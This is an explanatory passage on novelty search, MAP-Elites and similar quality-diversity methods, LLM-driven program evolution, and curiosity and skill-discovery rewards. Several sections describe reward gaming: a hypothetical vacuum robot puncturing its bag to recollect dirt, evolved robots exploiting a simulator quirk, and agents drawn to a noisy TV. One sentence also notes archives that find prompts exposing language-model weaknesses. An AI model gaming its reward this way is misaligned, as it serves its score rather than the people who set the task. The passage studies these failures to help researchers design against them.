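The stopping test also depends on the task, because it checks whether a robot has reached the exit. Without that check, the search would have treated a robot that reached the exit like any other robot with a new end position.

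Finally, someone has to choose a policy to use. For the walking robots, this meant measuring how far each one got. The archive may not contain a good policy, because it stores policies whose behaviour was new when they appeared. It could contain a robot that staggered to the four-metre point but not one that later walked there smoothly.

### Setting a minimum standard

One way to regain control is minimal-criteria novelty search, which gives a policy its novelty score only if it meets a basic standard, and zero otherwise. Lehman and Stanley proposed it in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), taking the idea from nature, where organisms must survive and reproduce but can do so in many different ways. In the open maze, the standard might require the robot to stay inside the boundary. The robot would then earn nothing for exploring the open ground outside, but would get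 no guidance about which way to go. Novak and Richmond-Crosset report that the method beat both pure novelty search and the task reward on a deceptive maze.

The standard has to be low enough for some early policies to meet it. If none does, they all score zero and selection becomes random. Gomes and colleagues describe a method that avoids this, which Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius used to generate game content. Candidates that meet the standard compete on novelty in one population, and the rest compete in a second population on how close they come to meeting it.

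A standard based on the task score can also make the search vulnerable to deception again. Gomes and colleagues tested a version of novelty search that gave a selection score of zero to every policy whose task score was below the current generation's median. It did better than pure novelty search in two of the less deceptive mazes but worse in two highly deceptive ones. In a highly deceptive maze, a robot on the right path may be farther from the goal than most other robots, so this rule would discard it.

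*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) uses a minimal criterion instead of a descriptor and an archive. It evolves mazes alongside the robots that have to navigate them, and a single run produced a broad range of mazes and robots that could solve them. This avoids the difficulty of choosing a descriptor, but it seems better suited to someone who wants many solved mazes than to someone who wants to solve a particular one.

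### Mixing in the task reward

Another repair is to reward novelty and success together. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

score(x) = (1 − w) × task score(x) + w × novelty score(x)

Both scores are on the same scale, and w is the weight on novelty. Changing w can change which policy wins. In an invented example, one robot is stuck in a dead end near the goal, with a task score of 0.9 and a novelty score of 0.1. Another has taken the first bend of the right corridor and scores 0.5 on the task and 0.6 on novelty. A third has driven off across open ground and scores 0.1 on the task and 0.8 on novelty.

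| Weight on novelty | Dead end | Right corridor | Open ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | **0.90** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.55** | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.575 | **0.625** |
| 1 (novelty only) | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.80** |

Only the even mix picks the robot in the right corridor. Gomes and colleagues similarly found that, in their six mazes, an even mix solved the task significantly more often than a mix with 75% novelty, which was little better than novelty alone. They caution that the best weight could depend on the task.

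They used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that treats the two scores as separate objectives and so needs no weight. It favours policies that no other policy beats on both scores. It solved the mazes about as often as the even mix and explored them more evenly. It explored only slightly less evenly than pure novelty search and found solutions faster.

Novak and Richmond-Crosset tried the even mix in their mazes without outer boundaries. In the medium maze, the mix reached the goal in 14.6 generations on average, compared with 29.3 for novelty search and 35.8 for the task reward. The mix made no real difference in the easy maze, which all three methods solved within five generations. In the hard maze, the mix failed in 1 of 11 runs, novelty search in 7 and the task reward in 4. With so few runs, the differences in average speed there were not statistically significant.

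These repairs give users more control, but they also bring back a score that a system could game. The maze experiments can't show how serious this is, because the task score in a maze is highest for a robot that has actually reached the goal. But if the vacuum cleaner's owner adds the weight of collected dirt to the novelty score, the robot can again raise its score by puncturing the bag and collecting the same dirt repeatedly. A minimum standard limits the reward for cheating. A robot that must collect ten grams of dirt to qualify could still do so with a punctured bag, but it would gain nothing by collecting the same dirt again after that.

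## How do quality-diversity methods such as MAP-Elites put quality back?

Quality-diversity methods bring back the task reward. Unlike a weighted sum of novelty and reward, they make each policy compete only against similar ones. In a search for fast walking robots, a heavy robot only has to outrun other heavy robots, even if light ones are generally faster.

Lehman and Stanley introduced the first such method, novelty search with local competition, in 2011. It compares each policy's performance with that of similar policies because, as Mouret and Clune (2015) explain in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers would not find the fastest of each kind. Each policy gets the usual novelty score and a local score, the share of its nearest neighbours that it outperforms. With 20 neighbours, a heavy robot that is faster than 18 of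 them gets a local score of 0.9. A light robot that is faster than only five of its neighbours gets 0.25, even if it is three times as fast as the heavy one. NSGA-II then selects parents using both scores, without needing weights to combine them. In the method's first test, a single run produced simulated creatures with different bodies and ways of walking.

However, the groups within which policies compete change during a run. Early on, there are few policies to compare, so a policy's nearest neighbours may be quite unlike it. The search also shifts from one region to another as each fills up, which Mouret and Clune found hard to predict.

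### MAP-Elites step by step

MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, fixes the groups in advance. It works as follows:

1. Choose a performance measure, such as a robot's speed.
2. Choose a descriptor made up of the features in which the solutions should differ, such as height and weight.
3. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, so that their combinations form a grid of cells.
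4. Generate some random solutions, measure them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
5. Pick a filled cell at random, make an altered copy of the solution in it, and measure the copy.
6. Put the copy in the cell that matches its own descriptor if that cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the budget runs out.

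The best solution found so far in a cell is its elite. All elites are equally likely to become parents, however they compare with the rest of the grid. The basic algorithm doesn't compute a novelty score. It encourages new behaviour only by accepting any solution that falls in an empty cell.

Take an invented grid with two heights and two weights, where performance is speed in metres per second. After the random start, three of the four cells are full:

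| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tall | 1.2 | empty |

Coverage is the share of cells the search has filled, here 3/4 or 75%. The QD score is the sum of the elites' performance over all filled cells, here 0.9 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.6.

The algorithm now copies the tall, light robot and happens to thicken its legs. The copy is tall and heavy and moves at only 0.2 metres per second. It is the slowest robot so far, so an ordinary search for speed would discard it. MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell is empty. The table below continues the example with two more copies.

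| Copy | Result | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall, heavy, 0.2 m/s | kept, since the cell is empty | 100% | 2.8 |
| Short, light, 0.8 m/s | discarded, since the occupant reaches 0.9 | 100% | 2.8 |
| Tall, heavy, 0.6 m/s | replaces the robot that reached 0.2 | 100% | 3.2 |

The second copy is four times as fast as the robot that entered just before it, but it competes only with the short, light robot.

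The QD score rises both when the search fills an empty cell and when it improves an elite, so the score alone may not show which happened. For example, ten elites that score 1.0 each and a hundred that score 0.1 each both give a QD score of 10. Reporting coverage as well helps distinguish these cases. Full coverage may be impossible, since physics can rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, so Mouret and Clune count only the cells that some solution can fill.

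MAP-Elites also fixes a weakness of the novelty search archive, which could keep a robot that staggered to the four-metre point but reject a later one that walked there smoothly. If performance is measured by energy efficiency, the smoother robot replaces the first one in its cell.

A grid requires the user to know the features and their ranges beforehand. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) describes archives that need no grid. These accept a solution if its descriptor is at least a set distance from all stored ones, or if it outperforms the stored solutions nearby. The distance needs some tuning, because if it is too small, solutions hardly compete and poor ones accumulate. Other methods also learn the descriptor, for example by training a neural network to compress a recording of a robot's movement into a few numbers.

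### A task reward in every cell

The performance measure in MAP-Elites is a task reward. It has less influence than in an ordinary search because it can't draw the whole population into one region, but it alone determines which solution each cell keeps, so a system can still game it.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's descriptor is where it stops and its performance is the weight of dirt collected. A robot that punctures its bag will outscore one that stops in the same square with its bag intact. Altered copies of the punctured robot will stop in other squares and outscore the robots there too. The search could end with a full grid of robots that all puncture their bags and differ only in where they stop.

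Mouret and Clune found something similar when they evolved soft robots in a simulator. Each robot was a block of up to 10 × 10 × 10 small cubes, each either empty or filled with one of four materials, including a stiff one like bone and two kinds of muscle. Performance was the distance covered in ten simulated seconds. The grid had 128 × 128 cells, based on the share of bone and the share of cubes filled. Among robots that filled about 7% of the block, the finished map showed a long, thin strip of unusually fast ones. They were all upright sheets one cube wide, which moved faster than thicker bodies because of a quirk in the simulator.

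The search still exploited the quirk, but the grid limited the damage. The sheets could not replace thicker robots, because those belonged in other cells. The strip was also easy to see on the map, whereas Mouret and Clune estimate that ordinary searches might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to find this region. Both benefits depend on a descriptor that separates the exploit from other behaviour. The share of cubes filled happened to separate them, but the vacuum cleaner's stopping place does not.

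Developers can also use failure as the performance measure. Janmohamed and Cully note that quality-diversity archives help find varied prompts that expose a language model's weaknesses.

### A six-legged robot that recovers from damage

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged walking robot for injuries. The robot had 18 motors, and its gait depended on 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values, which allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits. The descriptor reduced a gait to six numbers, the fraction of time that each foot spent on the ground. The researchers divided each fraction into five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Performance was the distance that a simulated copy of the robot walked forward in five seconds.

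The experiment compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, which tries random gaits and keeps the best one for each cell. The figures are medians over eight runs.

| | MAP-Elites | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled after 1 million evaluations | 10,670 (68%) | 5,928 (38%) |
| Cells filled after 20 million evaluations | 12,968 (83%) | 8,624 (55%) |
| Average speed of stored gaits after 20 million | 0.22 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
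| Fastest gait after 20 million | 0.40 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

Multiplying the number of filled cells by the average speed gives rough QD scores of 2,850 and 520. Most of that gap comes from speed rather than coverage. Good gaits of different types often share a lot, so a small change to a good gait of one type can produce a good gait of another, while random sampling doesn't build on earlier gaits. But random sampling is a weak baseline, and this comparison doesn't show how MAP-Elites would do against a direct search for speed.

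The stored gaits then gave a damaged robot a list of things to try. The robot didn't need to find out what had broken. It began with the speed of each gait in the simulation and corrected these predictions as it went along:

predicted speed = simulated speed + correction

The correction starts at zero. If the simulation gave a gait 0.35 metres per second and the damaged robot manages only 0.05, the correction for that gait becomes about −0.30. A statistical model called a Gaussian process also lowers the predictions for gaits with similar foot contacts, by less the more they differ from the tested gait. The robot next tries the gait with the highest total of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait. When the robot lost a leg, for example, predictions fell across large areas of the map, and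 some of the remaining good gaits were those that used the missing leg least.

Cully and colleagues ran 40 tests of each condition on the physical robot. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait in which the robot always stands on three legs while it moves the other three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found with the map (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
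| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with a damaged or missing leg, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to settle on a new gait. Making the map took 40 million simulated gaits and two weeks on a 16-core computer, but this had to happen only once, before any damage.

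Further tests in simulation suggest that most of the full method's speed came from the map. The researchers removed one leg at a time and allowed 17 trials. The full method reached 0.26 metres per second, and trying random gaits from the map reached 0.21. The same kind of statistical search, applied directly to the 36 numbers without a map, reached only 0.04. The gap remained after 150 trials, when the full method reached 0.31 and the search without a map reached 0.08.

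The robot can't recover if the map contains no suitable movement. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin, using the gripper's position as the descriptor. The arm succeeded every time in 12 of 14 damage conditions, but only 60% and 80% of the time in the other two, where the movements that would have worked were outside the map. The researchers mainly blamed their simple descriptor, which left out important ways in which the arm's movements could differ.

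### Why a map can beat a direct search

In a test with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that a search trying to fill thousands of cells found a better best solution than one devoted to a single goal, even though it divided its effort among the cells. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves. Performance was the share of the 256 possible images it got right. The descriptor recorded the network's total connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules.

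Over 20 runs with the same budget, MAP-Elites found significantly better networks than a direct search for performance, even when only the best network from each run counted. It also beat novelty search with local competition. Mouret and Clune say the direct search probably gets stuck at a local optimum because the task is deceptive.

In one MAP-Elites experiment, most elites had a parent in a nearby region of the map, and none in the sample had a parent more than halfway across it. But the full ancestries of four elites passed through many different regions, and all four began with the same random network. A lineage can therefore improve in one cell, move to another, and later return to beat the first cell's elite. Researchers call this goal switching, because each cell acts as a separate goal and the elite for one goal may be a stepping stone to another.

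The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which Mouret and Clune cite. MAP-Elites found better solutions in each cell than a separate search for that cell did. If the cells didn't help one another, sharing the budget across them should have brought no advantage.

MAP-Elites does not always have this advantage. With the soft robots, its best robot was not significantly faster than the best from a direct search, although it filled far more of the grid. Its elites also fell further short of the best known robot for their cells than the direct search's did, probably because MAP-Elites spread its search over thousands of cells while the direct search concentrated on a few. Only eight MAP-Elites runs and seven direct runs had finished when Mouret and Clune wrote the paper, and they described all of their data as preliminary.

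### When the descriptor has nothing to do with quality

*Quality Diversity* shows that the choice of descriptor can determine whether such a search works. Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor aligned if finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones. A robot's end position in a maze is aligned with reaching the exit, because a robot that keeps finding new end positions will eventually find the exit. But people often want variety in something unrelated to quality, such as the number of legs on a walking robot. Changing the number of legs doesn't by itself make a robot walk better.

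Pugh and colleagues studied this with an unaligned descriptor that divided each run into five equal periods and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, and a robot could produce any of these patterns without reaching the exit. The task reward was straight-line closeness to the exit, which is deceptive in a maze with dead ends. They judged the results afterwards by the true driving distance, which the search did not use.

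MAP-Elites can fill its entire grid and still have poor solutions in many cells. In a fairly easy maze, the highest possible QD score was 1,024,000, or 1,000 for each cell. Most MAP-Elites runs with the direction descriptor scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three of the 20 runs scored only about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. All three had filled the grid, but many cells contained robots that just drove around inside the trap near the start.

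The problem was worse in two larger mazes. Every method that used only the direction descriptor made significantly less progress through them than a plain search for the exit. In the harder maze, only one of these methods found the exit, and it produced just two solutions in 20 runs. Methods that used the end position always did significantly better than the plain search. In the harder maze, they also produced a better collection of robots facing in different directions, although they weren't searching for variety in direction.

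Local competition still follows the task reward, so if that reward is deceptive, the winner in each cell may be the robot that gets furthest into a dead end. An aligned descriptor gives the search another way out by keeping robots that end up in new places, whereas an unaligned one keeps robots that face in new directions but remain stuck.

To fix this, Pugh and colleagues used both descriptors at once. Their most reliable method scored each robot separately on how new its end position was, how new its pattern of directions was, and how well it did compared with robots that had similar patterns. It was among the best methods in all three mazes. For MAP-Elites, they kept two grids and offered each new robot to both. Combining the descriptors in a single grid would be impractical, since two grids of 1,024 cells would become one with over a million.

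They also suggest testing a descriptor before relying on it, by running novelty search with that descriptor alone. If this does better than a direct search for the goal, the descriptor is probably aligned well enough to help.

Keeping only the best solution in each cell can hold back the search, because a discarded solution might have been a stepping stone to a better one. Pugh and colleagues tested a version of MAP-Elites that added a second place to each cell, where a robot that lost to the elite had a 30% chance of being stored. With the robot's end position as the descriptor, this version made significantly more progress than standard MAP-Elites in both large mazes.

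An unaligned descriptor does little harm when the task is easier. Cully and colleagues repeated their damage tests with six features picked at random from a list of 63, and the robot still recovered well. Fast gaits probably exist for many values of those features, and a simple search can find them fairly directly.

### Language models as the source of variation

MAP-Elites needs a way to alter its solutions. Random changes work for a list of 36 numbers, but they usually break a computer program. Language models can generate sensible changes to an existing program, so researchers have used them in place of random mutation.

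*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of this kind. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any new version. AlphaEvolve gives Google's Gemini models a parent program and some other earlier programs from its database, and prompts them for an improvement. It then runs the new program, scores it, and adds it to the database. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system uses MAP-Elites or "islands" to balance the score against variety in features such as program length. Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange programs.

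AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems in which the goal is to find an object with the best possible value of some property. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

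These systems depend heavily on a task reward. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, so it can't take on tasks that require manual experiments. Writing that score can also be hard work, even with an archive of varied programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

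Later systems keep the basic rule of MAP-Elites. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for better document-retrieval algorithms, places programs in a grid by their length and by how much their text differs from that of other programs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives each island its own grid, with ten intervals for each feature. Two programs can look quite different and do exactly the same thing, so text-based features can treat them as diverse. Novelty search avoids this problem by comparing behaviours.

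Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, use an archive of fixed size without a grid. One of their rules for choosing parents gives each program a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(F − m))) × 1/(1 + N)

F is the program's score, m is the median score, λ sets how strongly the score affects the weight, and N is the number of offspring the program already has. A program with a median score and no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A much better program with a first factor of 0.9 and eight offspring gets 0.9/9 = 0.1. The system would choose the median program five times as often, which gives it a chance to become a stepping stone.

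To avoid evaluating near-duplicates, ShinkaEvolve also turns the code of each proposal into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for programs on the same island. If the similarity to any of them is above 0.95, a language model decides whether the proposal is different enough to run.

One test was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 evaluations, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands. When Lange and colleagues always chose the best program as the parent, the search improved quickly and then levelled off, while the weighted rule kept improving. Always starting again from the original program did worst. Rejecting near-duplicates helped substantially, although the language model's judgement added little to the similarity check. Variety helped here in pursuit of a numerical goal that people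 had set, and Lange and colleagues name the need for such a goal as a limitation.

A language model tends to produce some kinds of output more than others, so an archive filled by a single model may have gaps. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tried to fill such gaps by using several different models. It tested the idea on Core War, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer memory and try to crash one another. The descriptor had two parts: the program's length multiplied by its average survival time, and the share of memory it touched. Performance depended on how well a program survived against its opponents.

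Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic each filled their own archive and passed their best program to the others after every round. Donaghy and Rastogi then merged the archives, keeping the best program for each cell. They compared this setup with one model working alone and with four copies of the same model, using nearly the same total number of model calls in each case.

| Source of variation | Coverage | QD score |
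|---|---|---|
| One model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies of one model covered no more of the grid than a single model did, so the wider coverage seems to come from the differences between models. The QD score rose by 124% while coverage rose by 28%, so the average score in a filled cell went up by about 75%. The rise in QD score is harder to interpret than the rise in coverage, because a program's score depends on its opponents and the three set-ups produced different opponents. A caption in the paper also contradicts the table by listing the four copies as having the highest final QD score.

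Donaghy and Rastogi ran a fairer test of quality by pitting the best programs against a fixed set written by people. Each of the four models did best as part of the mixed group, but the margins were often small. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 won or drew 85.0% of these fights when the model worked in the mixed group, 82.5% when it worked with copies of itself and 77.5% when it worked alone. Results for both groups varied by around ten percentage points between runs. The evidence is stronger for the gain in coverage than for the gain in quality, and so far it all comes from a single game.

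## What do curiosity and skill-discovery rewards do in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning usually trains one policy, which has no population of other policies to be compared with. An agent that sees millions of camera images also can't practically store them all in an archive. Researchers therefore train a neural network on the agent's past experience and use it as the memory. They reward the agent for the network's prediction errors, which tend to be smaller on inputs like those it has trained on.

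This intrinsic reward serves the same purpose as the novelty score, but the agent receives it at every step instead of once per run, so the training algorithm can identify which actions led to something new.

### Curiosity as prediction error

The best-known version rewards an agent for failing to predict what its own actions will do. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained game-playing agents on this reward alone. Each step of a game works like this:

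1. A prediction network takes the current screen x_t and the agent's action a_t, and predicts a short list of numbers, called features, that will describe the next screen.
2. The agent acts, and a second network φ computes the features of the screen that actually follows.
3. The agent receives the squared distance between the two lists as its reward.
4. The prediction network trains on what happened, so the same event pays less next time.

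As a formula, with f for the prediction network:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

If the network predicts (0.2, 0.5) and the true features are (0.6, 0.2), the reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25.

The choice of features matters, much as the choice of descriptor does in novelty search. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Features from a network with fixed random weights worked well. So did features from a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive screens. This training makes the features mainly describe things the agent can affect.

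Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. The curious agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

### What curious agents achieved

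The study covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game score only to measure the results. Agents with the action-based features outscored a randomly acting agent in about 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features in about 70% (a caption in the appendix gives 71% and 67%). Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself.

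In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained in parallel on 2,048 copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

Breakout shows why this can work. Hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict, so curiosity and the score both reward hitting bricks. Burda and colleagues suggest that games often work this way because designers use novelty to draw players through them. Homes aren't designed like this, so a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for finding unfamiliar views may not clean the floor.

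Even in games, training agents for curiosity did not always raise their scores. In single-player Pong, games became longer while the score levelled off, because the agent kept the ball bouncing instead of trying to win. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, agents trained for curiosity could do worse than agents acting at random.

Curiosity is more dependable when it supplements a task reward that the agent rarely receives. In a nine-room maze with a single reward for reaching the last room, an agent trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

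### The noisy television

Suppose the maze contains a television that switches to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can't predict the next channel, however long it trains, so every press earns a reward. The rest of the maze gives less reward as it becomes familiar. An agent rewarded for surprise should therefore end up in front of the television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

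Surprise can be measured as −log p, using the natural logarithm, where p is the probability that the prediction network gave to what actually happened. With 30 equally likely channels, even a perfect predictor gives each a probability of 1/30, so each press earns log 30 ≈ 3.40, however long training continues. Walking down a familiar corridor earns almost nothing, because the network gives the right outcome a probability close to 1.

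Burda and colleagues had not seen this effect in their games, so they added the television to the nine-room maze. The television slowed learning drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. These agents also received a reward for reaching the goal, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent driven only by curiosity would do.

The noisy-TV problem affects methods that reward errors in predicting the next observation. Even an event that isn't random keeps earning reward if the network is too weak to learn to predict it or the agent can't see what causes it. Novelty search can avoid the problem if its behavior descriptor leaves out what the television shows. For example, if the descriptor records only where a robot stops, the robot gains nothing from changing channels.

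An early remedy was to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for the size of its errors. A random channel would soon stop producing reward, since practice doesn't make it more predictable. But measuring how much each new observation improves the network takes a lot of computation, so this approach is hard to use on a large scale.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheaper remedy, which was to ask the network a question whose answer doesn't depend on chance. The method uses two networks:

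1. The target network f has random weights that never change. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers.
2. The predictor network f̂ sees the same screen and tries to produce the same list.
3. The agent's reward is the squared difference, r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².
4. The predictor trains on the screens the agent has visited, so its error on them falls.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the same screen always produces the same ones. Suppose the target outputs (0.3, −0.8) for a new room and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2). The reward is the squared error, 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. After several visits, the predictor might output (0.28, −0.75), and the reward drops to about 0.003.

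A television with 30 fixed pictures would stop producing a reward once the predictor had learned all 30, even if their order stayed random. Static is harder because every image is different, so the reward fades only if the predictor learns to handle static in general.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. An agent trained without the game's score found up to 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In the best set-up, four of the five runs reached a top score of 6,700. Its scores were not consistently high, because the agent had no reason to keep collecting objects once this became repetitive. When the game's score was added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and beat the average human score.

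The agents explored more when the curiosity reward carried over from one life to the next, so that dying on a risky jump lost them only the time needed to get back. Burda and colleagues did not carry the game's score over in this way, because an agent could then have collected an early reward, died on purpose and repeated this forever.

### Learning many skills at once

A curious agent may abandon a behaviour once it becomes familiar. Skill discovery instead trains a set of behaviours that the agent can use again later. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a widely used method called DIAYN, after the paper's title. It works as follows:

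1. At the start of each run, pick a skill number z at random and give it to the policy, which keeps it for the whole run.
2. At each step, show a classifier the agent's current state s, such as the positions of a robot's joints. The classifier gives each skill a probability, q(z|s).
3. Reward the agent according to the probability of the correct skill.
4. Train the classifier to guess better and the policy to earn more.

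The reward is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, p(z) = 0.25. If the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.25 = −0.105 + 1.386 ≈ 1.28.

| Probability given to the correct skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.05 | −1.61 |

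*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) describes the average reward as an estimate of the logarithm of the effective number of skills. An average of 1.28 corresponds to e^1.28 ≈ 3.6 distinct skills out of a possible four.

Subtracting log p(z), which is the same for every skill here, makes the reward positive whenever the classifier does better than chance. Without this term, the agent would receive −0.105 at every step even if the classifier were 90% sure of the skill, so the agent would do best to end the run as soon as possible.

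DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. If two skills occupy neighbouring areas, random actions will sometimes carry one into the other's area and cause the classifier to misidentify the skill. The skills therefore tend to move apart.

Unlike novelty search, DIAYN needs no archive and no hand-chosen distance between behaviours. In simulation, a two-legged "half-cheetah" trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a controller to choose among the skills. With this controller, the half-cheetah learned to jump hurdles and the ant learned to visit a series of points. Standard reinforcement learning did poorly on both tasks.

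### Why a raised leg can be enough

The classifier only has to tell the skills apart, however small or useless the differences are. Suppose a four-legged robot stands still and raises a different leg for each of four skills. The classifier soon recognises every pose with near certainty, so each skill earns almost the maximum reward of 1.39 per step. Running in four different directions has the same maximum reward but would be much harder to learn.

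Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that a slight difference can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. The reward for random actions was meant to counter this, but later researchers still found that such methods mostly learned static skills. DIAYN's users can also limit the classifier's input. If the input is only the position of the ant's centre of mass, raising a leg barely helps to distinguish one skill from another, so the ant has to move. This improved the ant's results on the navigation task, but it means a person must again choose which differences count.

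Later methods reward movement directly. They describe a skill as a direction z on an internal map, and pay the agent for moving that way:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Here φ places each state on the map, and s′ is the state after s. An agent that holds a pose earns no reward, because φ(s′) and φ(s) are then the same. The distance between two states on the map can't exceed a chosen measure of how different they are, which stops the map from stretching without limit. The LSD method uses the ordinary distance between states as this measure, and METRA uses the number of steps needed to get from one to the other.

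### Steering skill discovery

Skill-discovery rewards can make a robot move more without making it move well or safely. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Do's and Don'ts* that a four-legged robot trained with METRA learned to move mainly by rolling. When they declared half of the ground hazardous, METRA explored that half too, because its reward treated both halves the same.

Eight short videos, four of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour, guided the robot's training. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart and gave each movement a score between 0 and 1, which was multiplied by the METRA reward. A movement with a METRA reward of 2 would earn 1.8 if its score was 0.9, but 0.2 if its score was 0.1. The robot learned to run upright in all directions, although the videos showed running in only a few. In other tests, robots trained this way kept out of a hazardous area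 and avoided rolling and flipping. The method failed when it rewarded wanted behaviour without penalising unwanted behaviour.

A hand-written reward was enough to keep the robot on the safe side, but one did not work for the half-cheetah. Kim and colleagues rewarded running and subtracted a penalty for flipping. Running sometimes triggered the penalty, which seems to have discouraged the half-cheetah from running at all.

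Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, instead trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of movements and added its score to the LSD reward. Once the skills were learned, a controller had to reach random points in a room by choosing among them. The controller received no information about the room's four hazardous areas, and the cost in the table measures how much the robot passed through them.

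| Method | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| LSD, no steering | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| LSD with learned preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Adding learned preferences to LSD nearly halved its cost and hardly affected its success. The method in the last row used the same kind of preferences but pursued diversity only after a skill scored well on them. It was safer, but its skills covered less of the room, so the controller reached fewer goals.

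The benefit depended on the amount of feedback. With only 40 comparisons, the steered skills were about as unsafe as LSD's. The weight on the preference score also matters, since a negative weight would produce skills that people dislike. These experiments simulated human choices with a formula. In a separate test, the three researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in about an hour and got similar but noisier results.

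Comparisons become less useful when people want several kinds of skill, because it makes little sense to ask whether running is better than kicking a ball. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask a person to label each movement as one of several relevant kinds or as irrelevant. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance that a comparison is informative falls as 1/n, where n is the number of kinds, while the chance for a label doesn't depend on n. They reserve an equal share of the skills for each relevant kind, so the agent can't learn only the easiest kinds. The method found more kinds of relevant behaviour in simulated robots, though the feedback was again simulated.

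The diversity reward worked as designed when agents learned to roll or enter hazardous areas. Both are distinct ways to move, and the reward did not measure whether people wanted them. The steering methods add a second reward for what people want, and their success depends on how accurately that reward captures it.

### Descriptors without a designer

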